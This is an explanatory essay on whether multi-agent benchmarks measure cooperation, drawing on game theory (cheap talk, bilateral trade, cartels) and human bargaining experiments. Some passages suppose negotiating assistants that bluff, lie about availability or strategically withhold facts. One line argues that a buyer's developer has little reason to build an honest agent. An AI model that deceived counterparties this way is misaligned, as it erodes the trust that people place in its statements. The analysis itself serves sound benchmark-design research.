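# Multi-agent benchmarks with shared or hidden information, and whether they measure cooperation

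## Goals and information in multi-agent benchmarks

A multi-agent benchmark is a standard test in which two or more AI agents act in one environment and are scored on the result. Researchers built the older ones, mostly from games, for agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward). Newer ones test LLM agents, which are large language models that act over several turns by sending messages or choosing actions. Many of these benchmarks are presented as tests of cooperation. Two design choices heavily affect what researchers can learn about cooperation from the scores: whether the agents have the same goal, and whether each agent sees the whole situation.

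### One meeting, four tasks

Suppose two assistants have to book a one-hour meeting between Ana and Ben, with each assistant acting for one of them. Ana wants 11:00 and Ben wants 13:00, but each would have to move something important to make the other's preferred time. Meeting at 11:00 is worth 10 points to Ana and 2 to Ben, 13:00 is worth 2 to Ana and 10 to Ben, and 15:00 is worth 7 to each. If the assistants don't book a meeting, Ana and Ben both get 0 points.

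In the first case, the assistants share a goal and both see both calendars. Each receives the total, which is 14 for a meeting at 15:00 and 12 for either of the other slots. Either assistant can work out the best slot alone, so they need to cooperate only to write down the same one. This is hard only when two slots tie for best.

If the assistants still share a goal but each sees only its own side's calendar, neither can find the 15:00 slot alone. Cooperation then means telling the other assistant what it needs to know and acting on what it says in return. Neither gains by lying, because a bad slot is equally bad for both. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) resembles this setup. Five LLM agents with private calendars schedule a series of three-person meetings and try to keep the penalties for moving existing appointments low.

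In the next version, both calendars are open again, so both assistants know the facts, but each earns only its own principal's points. Each now has a private objective, and the game is mixed-motive, meaning that their interests partly agree (any meeting is better than none) and partly conflict (over which meeting). Cooperation here means settling for 15:00 when holding out might have made the other side give way.

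When the assistants have private objectives and each has only a partial view, Ana's assistant can claim that 15:00 is impossible, and Ben's assistant cannot check. Cooperation then includes being honest even when that works against the assistant's own objective. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) contains such a task, with 50 pairs of calendars. The two principals are team leads with no authority over each other, and each assistant sees only its own principal's calendar. In one pair, the principals ask for 11:00 and 13:00, and each time conflicts with a high-priority meeting on the other principal's calendar.

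All four tasks can end with the same entry in two calendars, so a completion rate cannot tell them apart. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), a study of training small models to negotiate for a user, makes the gap explicit. Any slot that both sides can manage completes the task, but the assistant's reward is

(v(t) − v_min) / (v_max − v_min),

where v(t) is the value of the agreed slot to its own principal and v_min and v_max are the lowest and highest values on offer. Ana's assistant would earn 1 for a meeting at 11:00, 0.625 for 15:00 and 0 for 13:00, the same as for no meeting. The distinction matters in practice: in Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, the frontier models of early 2026 usually completed the scheduling task but frequently accepted poor times for their user.

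This reward is a measure of advocacy, though, and I think it would be a mistake to read it as a measure of cooperation.

In the study, the two sides have opposing value functions, so one assistant's gain tends to be the other's loss, and they cannot both get perfect scores in the same negotiation.

### The formal models

The simplest model of a team is a multi-agent Markov decision process. The environment is in state s, each agent i picks an action aᵢ, and the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) moves the environment to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). Every agent sees s and receives the same reward R(s, a). The meeting with a shared goal and open calendars fits this model.

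A decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, adds an observation function. Agent i receives its own observation oᵢ instead of seeing the state s, and must choose actions based on its own history of observations and actions. The agents still share one reward and try to maximise its expected sum over time, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ.

A partially observable stochastic game replaces the single R(s, a) with one reward per agent, Rᵢ(s, a), so the team no longer has a single number that every agent is trying to raise. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the Dec-POMDP from this model by its shared reward. *CoDreamer* (2024), a paper on agents that learn to communicate, turns four games with individual rewards into Dec-POMDPs by giving every agent the sum of those rewards.

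A Bayesian game adds private types. Each player i has a type θᵢ, which only that player knows, and payoffs depend on the types as well as the actions. The players share a probability distribution p over types, and each one weighs its options by averaging over what the others might be:

Uᵢ(aᵢ | θᵢ) = Σ p(θ₋ᵢ | θᵢ) · uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ),

where θ₋ᵢ stands for the other players' types, a₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ) for what they do given those types, and the sum runs over all the types they could have. Say Ana's assistant insists on 11:00 and claims that 15:00 is impossible. Ben's assistant gives probability q to a bluff that would collapse if it held out. Conceding yields 2 points. Holding out yields 7 with probability q and otherwise nothing, so it pays when q exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. No such calculation arises in the shared-goal versions, where Ana's assistant has no motive to bluff.

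### Imperfect and incomplete information

Game theorists distinguish two kinds of hidden information. Under imperfect information, a player does not see part of the state or some past moves. Under incomplete information, a player does not know the other players' payoffs. Poker has imperfect information because the cards are hidden, but everybody knows what winning the pot is worth.

Overcooked, a cooking game in which two chefs fill soup orders, provides an example of the reverse case. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes the game as fully observable, then considers a human who dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes. An agent trained with a varied pool of partners ignored the tomato plan and added onions. The resulting mixed soups matched no order and earned nothing. The agent could see every object in the kitchen but not the human's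 preferences.

The literature uses the terms "complete information" and "incomplete information" loosely. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) defines complete information in the standard way, as common knowledge of payoffs and available strategies, but one of its diagrams equates incomplete information with partial observability. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes its games as having incomplete information because the agents start without the rules and have to discover them by playing.

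The blur is understandable, because in 1967 the economist John Harsanyi showed how to treat incomplete information as imperfect information. He imagined a chance move that deals each player a type at the start, like a card, so the same mathematics covers both. A benchmark designer can still vary the two separately. A teammate who cannot see a card can take a hint about it at face value, while a player who does not know what the other side wants must first decide whether to believe its messages.

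The other player's strategy is a separate kind of hidden information. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where past moves are visible and payoffs are fixed. The agents received no label identifying their opponent and had to infer its strategy from the moves.

### Where well-known benchmarks fall

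The table groups seven benchmarks by the agents' goals and by what each agent can see. *MINDGAMES* (2026), a competition for LLM agents, uses games chosen on the same two criteria.

| Benchmark | Goals | View | What a player does not see or know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overcooked | Shared | Full | The partner's habits and plans |
| Hanabi | Shared | Partial | Its own cards |
| StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) | Shared | Partial | Everything outside its sight range |
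| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Private, payoffs known | Full view of past moves | The other player's strategy and current move |
| Melting Pot | Mostly private; some games of common interest | Partial | Distant parts of the map; at first, the rules |
| Diplomacy | Private, payoffs known | Open board, closed talks | Other players' conversations and pending orders |
| Werewolf | Shared within a secret faction, opposed between factions | Partial | Other players' roles, and so their goals |

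Overcooked is the clearest case of players sharing a goal and seeing the whole game state. Carroll, Shah and colleagues built the research version for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). They model it as a multi-agent Markov decision process and give all players 20 points for each soup served. A later version, Overcooked V2, adds hidden information.

In Hanabi and SMAC, teammates share a goal, but each sees only part of the game. In Hanabi, a card game for two to five players, each player sees everyone's hand except their own, and the team scores up to 25 points by playing cards in order. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) calculates that a team can give at most 29 hints, too few to spell out every card it needs, so good players also draw information from which hint a partner chose. In SMAC, each agent controls one soldier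 with a sight range of nine units and cannot tell whether a teammate beyond that range is alive or dead. The game's built-in script controls the opposing army, so that army is part of the environment.

Melting Pot is a suite of games that don't all fit in one category. Leibo and colleagues define the games as partially observable with individual rewards, but the games range from pure common interest to pure competition. In Clean Up, players earn reward by picking berries, which stop growing unless somebody spends time cleaning the river. This is a social dilemma because each player gains by leaving the cleaning to others, but all do better if everyone helps. The prisoner's dilemma is the same problem with two players and two possible moves.

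Diplomacy, a board game of alliances in Europe before the First World War, hides no pieces. Players negotiate in private and reveal their written orders simultaneously. Everybody knows that everybody wants territory, so what a player lacks is knowledge of the others' deals and intentions. (Simultaneous moves count as imperfect information in the strict sense. The grid ignores this, or the prisoner's dilemma would count as partly observable too.)

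Werewolf comes closest to a Bayesian game with private types. In Secret Mafia, the variant in *MINDGAMES*, each of six players receives a secret role in either an informed minority or an uninformed majority. The role determines which side a player wants to win, so hiding it also hides the player's payoffs.

Shared goals are appealing partly because they are convenient. Samvelyan and colleagues point out that with a cooperative problem, evaluators avoid the awkward choice of which opponents to test against, which they have to make in games with separate payoffs.

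### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score reflects the quality it is supposed to measure. Carroll and colleagues explicitly use the reward that a pair collects in 400 time steps "as a proxy for coordination ability", reasoning that high reward in their kitchens requires good coordination. Three questions test whether such a proxy is valid. Can an agent score well without cooperating? Does a low score show a failure to cooperate, or something else? Does the score predict behaviour in other settings?

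A team can score well without cooperating if its players are individually skilled. Mixed teams of humans and AI systems did well in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag, but Carroll and colleagues suspect that this was simply because the AI players were strong. Of their own five kitchens, only Forced Coordination has a layout that stops either chef from serving a dish alone. Hidden information does not ensure that a high score reflects cooperation, since teams can often do well without using it, as Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) found in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*.

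Private objectives also let an agent raise its own score at another's expense. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a player gets the highest payoff by defecting against a cooperator. Melting Pot's main score averages only the rewards of the agents under test, so a group can score well by exploiting the unfamiliar players around it. Leibo and colleagues suggest measuring the effect on those players' rewards as a secondary metric.

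Low scores are at least as hard to interpret. *MASBench* (2026), which tests LLM agents on tasks with divided information, left the small model Llama-3.1-8B out of its scheduling and game tasks because it failed so often at long-range planning and at producing valid actions. Its scores on those tasks would have been weak evidence about cooperation. *CooperBench* reports that the coding agents it tested succeeded about 30% less often, on average, when working together than when working alone. That comparison at least accounts for what the agents can do alone, but the paper lists several kinds of causes for the failures: vague or badly timed messages, broken commitments, and wrong beliefs about what the partner was doing. Only broken commitments look much like unwillingness to cooperate, and even those could come from losing track of a promise.

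Judging a score fairly also requires knowing the performance ceiling, the best score attainable under the rules with the information the agents have. Zou and colleagues compare costs with those of a solver that sees every calendar. No agent in the test can do this, so they add fixed protocols that work from private calendars without language models. In one of these, participants send their full list of slot costs to the meeting's initiator, who picks the joint slot with the lowest cost. This protocol achieves low costs by giving up a lot of privacy. An LLM agent may burden its teammates by sharing less to protect its user, and cost alone doesn't distinguish this from poor cooperation.

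Models with similar completion rates can differ widely in avoidable cost. On the tasks where appointments differed in importance, GPT-5.4 Mini completed 76.8% of its meetings and Llama 4 Maverick completed 77.0%, but the avoidable cost per game was 1.49 for GPT-5.4 Mini and 0.24 for Llama. The comparison is rough because Llama played a third as many games and every model's result also depended on its partners.

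Whether a score predicts behaviour elsewhere depends a good deal on the agent's partners. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which both players receive the same payoff. The agent picks a branch that leads to 8 points if its partner plays perfectly, but the partner makes a mistake and both get 1. In a zero-sum game, a similar mistake by the opponent helps the agent, which planned for 3 points and gets 7. Training an agent against copies of itself is therefore safer preparation for beating people than for working with them. In their Overcooked experiments, agents trained this way did very well with themselves and far worse with a model of human play. The pattern was the same with real humans, though weaker. Bard and colleagues found that learned Hanabi policies were similarly unreliable in teams that had not trained together.

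Melting Pot trains agents in a game and then tests them with players they have never met, in more than 80 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) calls the ability being tested social generalisation. In the original tests, agents that maximised the group's total reward often coped worse with new social situations than agents that each maximised their own, which is a problem for anyone trying to train cooperation through a shared goal. These were all reinforcement-learning agents from 2019 to 2021, trained on the same games they were tested on. LLM agents have much broader training, so their performance with unfamiliar partners may not drop by the same amount, but a high score among copies of one model still leaves doubt about how it will treat other partners.

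## What theory predicts when goals or facts are private

### Teams with a shared goal

When agents share a goal, extra information can never lower the best result they can reach, as long as it is true and passing it on uses no resources. The agents can always ignore the messages and follow the plan they would have followed without them, so the best plan with messages is at least as good. But this applies to the best possible plan, and an actual LLM agent that receives forty irrelevant messages may well do worse than one that receives none.

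Finding the best joint plan is hard when teammates observe different things. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2000) shows this for the Dec-POMDP, a model of a team with one reward and separate observations. With two or more agents, deciding whether any joint plan earns an expected total reward of at least K within T steps is NEXP-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer could solve in exponential time if it could guess an answer and only had to check it. No algorithm can decide every case in polynomial time, and an exact method will most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst case. By comparison, a single agent can plan in polynomial time if it sees the whole state, and exact methods take exponential time if it sees only part of it.

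The second exponential comes from the number of possible plans. Suppose each agent has two possible actions, receives one of two observations after each action, and acts five times. Its plan must name an action for each of the 31 histories it could have when it acts (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16), which makes 2³¹ or about 2.1 billion possible plans. Two agents have about 4.6 billion billion pairs of plans. An agent working alone can summarize its history as a probability for each state and plan from that. Teams generally have no such summary, as *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2009) points out, because each member must act on local information alone.

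The proof uses a puzzle about tiles. Each of two agents sees one square of a huge grid and must choose a tile for it without knowing which square the other has. The agents lose a point if the two tiles break a rule, for example if the squares are neighbours and the tiles don't fit together. They can be sure of never losing a point only if they have agreed in advance on a consistent tiling of the entire grid. If they could tell each other their squares, they would only have to find two tiles that fit.

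The theorem describes how the difficulty of the worst cases grows as problems get larger, so it doesn't show that any particular benchmark is hard. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, which may all be easy. Goldman and Zilberstein's *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2004) considers teams whose combined observations reveal the state. If the agents also can't affect each other's situation or observations, the problem becomes NP-complete. Adding a single goal state and a uniform cost per action makes it solvable in polynomial time. The theorem is also about finding the best plan, and a team may score well with a far simpler one. To learn how hard a benchmark is, its designers have to solve it or at least try simple plans on it.

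### Cheap talk

When interests diverge, an agent with private facts may not want to report them accurately. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of this problem. A sender knows a fact and sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects both. Game theorists call the message cheap talk, meaning that sending it does not itself change either agent's payoff and the receiver cannot check it.

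Suppose the size of a repair, θ, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and only the contractor's assistant knows it. That assistant sends a message to the customer's assistant, which then sets a budget y. The customer wants the budget to match the job and loses (y − θ)². The contractor wants a slightly larger budget and loses (y − θ − b)², where the bias b is 1/20. Both assistants know everything else about this setup.

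Exact reporting cannot be stable here. If the customer's assistant believed every number, the contractor's assistant would report θ + 1/20 to get its preferred budget. The customer's assistant would learn to subtract 1/20, and the contractor's assistant would then add 1/10 instead.

Vague messages can survive, because a sender who wants to exaggerate has to jump a whole category. Divide the range from 0 to 1 at cut-points a₁, a₂ and so on, and let each message reveal only which interval θ lies in. The receiver's best reply is the midpoint of that interval. A sender whose θ falls exactly on a cut-point aᵢ must be indifferent between the messages on either side, or senders close to the cut-point would switch. Its preferred budget, aᵢ + b, therefore lies halfway between the two midpoints:

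aᵢ + b = (aᵢ₋₁ + 2aᵢ + aᵢ₊₁) / 4.

Rearranging gives

aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ = (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁) + 4b,

so each interval is longer than the one before it by 4b, which is 1/5 here. With N messages, these increases take up 2N(N − 1)b of the range, and that has to be less than 1 to leave room for the first interval. For b = 1/20 the increases take up 0.6 with three messages and 1.2 with four. At most three distinct messages can survive, and the first interval has length (1 − 0.6)/3 = 2/15.

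| Message | True size of the job | Budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Small" | 0 to 2/15 | 1/15 |
| "Medium" | 2/15 to 7/15 | 3/10 |
| "Large" | 7/15 to 1 | 11/15 |

The contractor's assistant can use any number of different words, but they will carry only three meanings. "Large" covers more than half the range because the contractor is biased upwards, which makes claims of a large job the least credible. A bias of 1/100 would allow seven meanings, while with a bias of 1/4 or more, no message conveys anything.

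The vagueness leaves both sides worse off. The customer's expected loss is about 0.016, compared with 0.083 if the assistants could not communicate and 0 if every report were exact and honest. The contractor's expected loss is 0.018, compared with 0.0025 under honest reports. The contractor would promise exact reports before learning θ, but once its assistant knows θ, it has a reason to break the promise.

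So an assistant that gives a vague answer here may be playing its best available strategy, and it would be a mistake to mark it down for incompetence. However, an assistant that cannot estimate the size of a repair would give much the same answer.

The limit of three also depends on messages being free and impossible to check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose the contractor's assistant could attach a surveyor's report that proves θ. An assistant with a larger job than the average among silent assistants would attach the report, since silence would earn it too small a budget. That lowers the average among those still silent, which gives assistants with the next-largest jobs a reason to disclose, and so on until silence signals the smallest possible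 job. A benchmark where agents can forward a document therefore has a different equilibrium from one where they can only describe it.

In Kartik's own model, the sender can lie, but lying lowers its payoff, which can make messages more informative. This model may fit LLM agents better than pure cheap talk does when their training discourages false statements, so an agent that reports θ exactly has not necessarily misunderstood the game. Pure cheap talk also always has an equilibrium in which the sender's messages carry no information about θ and the receiver ignores them, so theory doesn't guarantee even the three meanings.

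### Bilateral trade

Both sides in a negotiation usually have information they want to keep private. Suppose a seller values an object at c and a buyer values it at v. The two values are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, and each side knows only its own. A trade is worthwhile whenever v is greater than c, and it creates a gain of v − c for the two to split.

In a double auction, the seller names a price and the buyer names a price at the same moment. If the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two, and otherwise the seller keeps the object. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium in which each side shades its price in a straight line:

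seller asks (2/3)c + 1/4, buyer offers (2/3)v + 1/12.

If c is 0.3 and v is 0.7, the seller asks for 0.45, the buyer offers 0.55, and they trade at 0.50. If c is 0.4 and v is 0.6, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they don't trade, even though a trade would have produced a gain of 0.2. In general, they trade only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4.

That happens with probability 9/32, and the average gap between the values is then 1/2, so the expected gain is 9/64. If both sides knew both values, they would trade half the time with an average gap of 1/3, for an expected gain of 1/6. The equilibrium achieves about 84% of that gain.

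Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that better bargaining rules cannot eliminate the loss. Their theorem concerns one seller, one buyer and a single indivisible object, under the following conditions:

- Each side knows its own value, and the two values are independent.
- Each value has a positive probability density throughout some interval, and the two intervals overlap.
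- Both sides are risk-neutral, and each side's payoff is the value of the object plus or minus money.
- Either side can stay out if it expects to lose, and it makes that choice knowing its own value.
- Nobody outside the trade adds money.

No mechanism that meets these conditions has an equilibrium in which the object is sold exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does. *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices* (Segal-Halevi and Hassidim, 2017) describes this as a conflict between four properties: voluntary participation, a balanced budget, honesty as each side's best strategy, and efficiency.

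The theorem can cover all possible rules because of the revelation principle. Under any rules, a mediator could ask both sides for their values in confidence and then play their equilibrium strategies for them. Neither side would gain by lying to the mediator, because if it did, it would also have gained by changing its strategy in the original game, which is impossible in equilibrium. It is therefore enough to study mechanisms in which honesty is optimal.

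However, getting both sides to report truthfully and still make every worthwhile trade requires an outside subsidy, because each side has to receive the whole gain. With c at 0.3 and v at 0.7, the buyer would pay only 0.3 and the seller would receive 0.7, so the subsidy would have to cover the other 0.4. Averaged over all values, the subsidy is at least 1/6, which is the entire expected gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that, without a subsidy, no voluntary mechanism can do better in the uniform case than the linear equilibrium of the double auction.

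The table compares it with three other arrangements for the same buyer and seller. The broker comes from the same paper. Under the fixed price, each side can only accept or refuse.

| Arrangement | When the object changes hands | Worthwhile trades made | Expected gain | Share of full-information gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both values known | v > c | 100% | 1/6 | 100% |
| Double auction, linear equilibrium | v − c ≥ 1/4 | 56% | 9/64 | 84% |
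| Fixed price of 1/2 | v ≥ 1/2 and c ≤ 1/2 | 50% | 1/8 | 75% |
| Broker maximising its own profit | v − c ≥ 1/2 | 25% | 1/12 | 50% |

The theorem does not cover every trade with private values. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a counterexample in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, all equally likely. A fixed price of 2 then produces every worthwhile trade. A benchmark designer who gives agents only a few possible values may therefore unknowingly violate the theorem's conditions. The result also depends on the assumption about money. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that, without it, efficient trade is possible in some natural examples.

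Segal-Halevi and Hassidim study prices set by someone outside the trade. For a single object, the impossibility does not hold if efficiency only requires making the trades that both sides accept at that price. It holds again when there are several units or several types of goods, which is more common in business negotiations.

### Choosing the performance ceiling

Suppose LLM agents play the uniform trading game and gain 0.12 per game on average. That is 72% of the full-information optimum of 1/6, but 85% of 9/64, the most that self-interested players can achieve in equilibrium. A benchmark that uses the full-information optimum as its ceiling counts the whole 28-point shortfall as failed cooperation, although more than half of it is unavoidable for self-interested players. Scores also depend on whether the benchmark measures gains or completed trades. Agents that played the linear equilibrium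 perfectly would achieve 84% of the optimal gains but complete only 56% of the worthwhile trades, because the trades they miss are the least valuable.

With a shared goal, the full-information optimum is often a fair standard, because teammates who can talk freely can pool what they know and do as well as one agent that sees everything. If the rules limit messages, as in Hanabi, the best achievable result may be lower. With private objectives but open facts, both sides can see which deals are worthwhile, so any failure to agree comes from the bargaining itself. The trade theorem applies when the objectives and the facts are both private.

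The appropriate ceiling depends on whom the agents represent. A developer who controls both agents can avoid the loss by making both honest, so the full-information optimum is a sensible target. A developer who represents only the buyer has little reason to build an honest agent, because it will get a worse deal when it meets a shrewd one.

The prediction also depends on whether agents can refuse to take part. Hao and colleagues name protocols that guarantee truthful signalling as an open problem for LLM agents. They say payments between agents are commonly required to make the intended strategy each agent's best choice and to sum to zero. In 1979, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed that a mechanism can meet both requirements and still be efficient. But some participants may expect to lose from such a mechanism and would stay out if they could. A company can order its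 own agents to take part, but not a customer's agent.

Real players can exceed a strategic ceiling of this kind, and people in laboratory experiments have sometimes exceeded the predicted trade efficiency. When LLM agents do so, at least one side must have departed from self-interested equilibrium play, perhaps by being more candid than served its interests. That could be better evidence of cooperation than a high score below the ceiling. Low scores are more ambiguous because games can also have bad equilibria. In the double auction, if the seller always asks for 1 and the buyer always offers 0, they never trade, and neither can gain by changing its price alone.

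Calculating the ceiling requires a probability distribution over the private values. Many natural-language negotiation tasks consist of a few hand-written scenarios, without giving the agents the probability of each one. The strategic optimum for these tasks is undefined until the designer adds a distribution and gives it to the agents.

### Repeated games with unseen actions

Repeated interaction can make cooperation worthwhile, because an agent that cheats risks retaliation later. When everyone can see past moves, the threat of retaliation may be enough without anyone carrying it out. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) analyzes how this changes when moves are hidden.

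In one model of a cartel, several firms agree to limit output and keep the price high, but each firm sees only its own output and the market price. The price also depends on random swings in demand, so a low price might mean that a firm cheated or merely that customers bought less. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. They limit output until the price falls below the trigger, then compete normally for a fixed number of periods before limiting output again.

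Let γ be a firm's expected profit per period while the cartel holds, δ its profit under normal competition, β the discount factor, and F the probability that the price falls below the trigger when nobody cheats. If the firms resume cooperation T periods after the price drop, membership is worth

V = δ/(1 − β) + (γ − δ) / (1 − β + (β − β^T)F).

The first term is what the firm would earn without the cartel. The second is the benefit of cooperating, which shrinks as punishments become longer or more frequent. But punishments have to be long and frequent enough to deter cheating. In equilibrium, the extra profit from producing a little more equals the expected loss from the added risk of setting off a punishment.

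No firm cheats in this equilibrium, and every firm knows it. When the price drops, they all understand that demand was weak, but they punish anyway. If they didn't, a firm could overproduce without consequences, and the cartel would collapse.

In an example from Green and Porter, prices are weekly, F is 0.025, and each punishment lasts ten weeks. The firms cooperate for 40 weeks on average before bad luck sets off a price war. They therefore spend a fifth of their time punishing each other, although no firm has cheated. These numbers are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s.

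Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, searched for the best symmetric equilibria of the same model and found some that use only two levels of output. The best equilibria can therefore switch between a friendly mode and a harsh one, as the simple trigger strategy does.

If a benchmark measured the share of rounds in which agents cooperate, the firms in the weekly example would score 80%, and an observer would probably mistake the scheduled punishments in the other rounds for broken trust. (The firms cooperate at their customers' expense, so a higher score would not be good for everybody.) An observer could also make the opposite mistake and see a scheduled punishment when an LLM agent retaliates after an unlucky round, though the agent may simply have misread what happened. The model can help tell the two apart, because its punishments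 stop on schedule and follow a signal that all the players saw. If each agent received its own private signal, they would have trouble agreeing on when a punishment had started.

### Information that prevents a trade

Hidden actions make cooperation harder, but making everything public can also do harm. Suppose two farmers have different land. In a wet year, one harvests 16 tonnes and the other 4, and in a dry year the harvests are reversed. Wet and dry years are equally likely. Each farmer's satisfaction is the square root of the tonnes he ends up with, so he dislikes risk. On his own, each has an expected satisfaction of (4 + 2)/2 = 3. If they agree to split the total before they know the weather, each gets 10 tonnes for certain and a satisfaction of about 3.16.

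Suppose a free and perfectly accurate forecast reaches both farmers before they have signed anything. The one who expects 16 tonnes will refuse to share, and both are back to an average of 3. The forecast has made each of them worse off, on average, by as much as losing one tonne from the certain ten. A team with a shared goal could still pool the harvest, but farmers with private objectives cannot, because the lucky one gains by refusing. The forecast would have done no harm if they had signed before it arrived.

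Gathering information can be profitable for one agent and worthless to the group. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) illustrates it with a market of identical people who trade claims to next year's corn. Each person will have 200 units in one possible state of the world and 80 in the other. If everybody learns in advance which state is coming, prices change but nobody's consumption does, and expected utility stays at 9.537. If only one person learns it, that person can trade at the old prices and raise their expected utility to 10.21.

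In Hirshleifer's model, public information becomes useful once people can act on it, for example by choosing an investment that pays off in the state that will occur. Someone who knows the state privately may not make that investment. In his numerical example, the informed person keeps investing for the state that will not occur, because claims on it still sell at a good price.

How often the harm outweighs the benefit depends on the economy. *The value of information in efficient risk-sharing arrangements* (Schlee, 2001) shows that better information makes everyone worse off if people share risks in competitive markets and their combined demand matches that of one imaginary person who owns all the wealth. *The Two Faces of Information* (2021) weighs this harm against the benefit of public information in helping people prepare for shocks on their own, and finds conditions under which the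 harm is greater.

Most agent benchmarks contain no insurance, so this effect will rarely explain their results. But it does mean that the amount of information shared cannot serve as a general measure of cooperation.

### Explaining silence

In the meeting example, suppose Ana's assistant never mentions that she is free at 15:00. It may lack that part of her calendar, or it may have the entry but fail to identify it as relevant. It may treat her calendar as confidential, or it may be withholding the time to get the meeting set for 11:00. The transcript and the score are the same in all four cases.

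Statisticians call this an identification problem. Several explanations predict the same data, so more data of the same kind cannot distinguish between them. A thousand more silent transcripts would make the estimated rate of silence more precise but would not show its cause.

Economists had the same difficulty with cartels. In Green and Porter's model, sudden price wars help keep a cartel's agreement going, though economists had usually taken them as a sign that it had broken down. In models where firms see everything, the threat of a price war always deters cheating, so prices never change and it is hard to tell from them whether the firms are colluding. Green and Porter point out that when actions are hidden, the same industry alternates between cooperating and competing, so an economist can compare the two.

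An experimenter can create such differences deliberately. If Ana's assistant speaks up once it has the full calendar, it lacked information before. If it speaks up when Ben's assistant asks directly about 15:00, it probably hadn't realised the information was relevant. If it speaks up when Ana authorises it to share her calendar, it was being cautious. To test for a conflict of interest, the experimenter can keep the facts and instructions the same and reward both assistants with the joint total. The experimenter can also automate one side of the exchange, as a later experiment does, so that only the other side's behaviour can cause a failure.

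Each of these changes can have a side effect. A direct question from Ben's assistant makes it obvious that 15:00 matters, but if Ana's assistant then denies that she is free, it is lying rather than leaving something out. A shared payoff removes the reason to hold out, but it may also make an assistant less protective of the calendar because the other side looks like a colleague.

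## Experiments with people

Since the 1970s, economists and psychologists have run experiments on bargaining games and group decisions in which they keep the payoffs the same, change only who knows what, and compare the outcomes.

### Bargaining over lottery tickets

In *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Murnighan (1982) asked pairs of people to split 100 lottery tickets by exchanging typed messages and proposals before a deadline. Someone who got 40 tickets had a 40% chance of winning their own prize, which was $20 for one player and $5 for the other. If the two didn't agree in time, neither won anything.

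*Laboratory Experimentation in Economics* (Roth, 1986) explains why the players bargained over tickets instead of cash. People differ in how much they dislike risk, and experimenters can't easily observe this, so they can't say exactly what a theory predicts for a given pair. When each player can only win a fixed prize or nothing, a player's utility is the chance of winning. Both players know how the tickets can be split, so in the technical sense they have complete information even if they don't know each other's prizes. The standard theories predict a 50/50 split in every case.

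Each player always knew their own prize. Roth and Murnighan varied who knew both prizes and whether this was common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. In half of the pairs, both players read the same instructions, which stated who would learn what. The other pairs read only that a player might learn the other's prize.

The lecture slides *Nash Bargaining* use a puzzle to show why this can matter. Two people wear red hats, and each sees only the other's. A bell rings every minute, and anyone who is sure their own hat is red must leave at the next bell. With only this information, nobody would ever leave. Then someone announces that at least one hat is red. Both people could already see that, but now each knows that the other knows it too. When neither leaves at the first bell, each realises that the other must also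 see a red hat, and both leave at the second.

The table combines the agreements that Roth describes with the disagreement rates in the slides.

| Who knew both prizes | Most common shares for the $20 player | No agreement, common knowledge | No agreement, not common knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither player | 50% | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 50% | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 50% or 20% | 19% | 33% |
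| Both players | 50% or 20% | 17% | 26% |

The 20/80 split gives each player an expected $4, while the 50/50 split gives the $20 player $10 and the $5 player $2.50. The 20/80 split was common only when the $5 player knew that the prizes differed. Crawford (2013) reports in *Behavioural Economics* that agreements in those conditions shifted more than halfway from equal tickets towards equal money.

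Common knowledge mostly affected whether the players agreed at all. If only the \$5 player knew both prizes, 19% of pairs failed to agree when both players knew this was the situation, and 33% failed when they didn't. Roth's explanation is that the \$5 player would say their prize was small and the \$20 player would honestly doubt it, but the \$5 player couldn't tell whether the doubt was sincere or a bargaining ploy. But when the \$5 player knew only their own prize, disagreement rates were slightly higher with common knowledge than without it.

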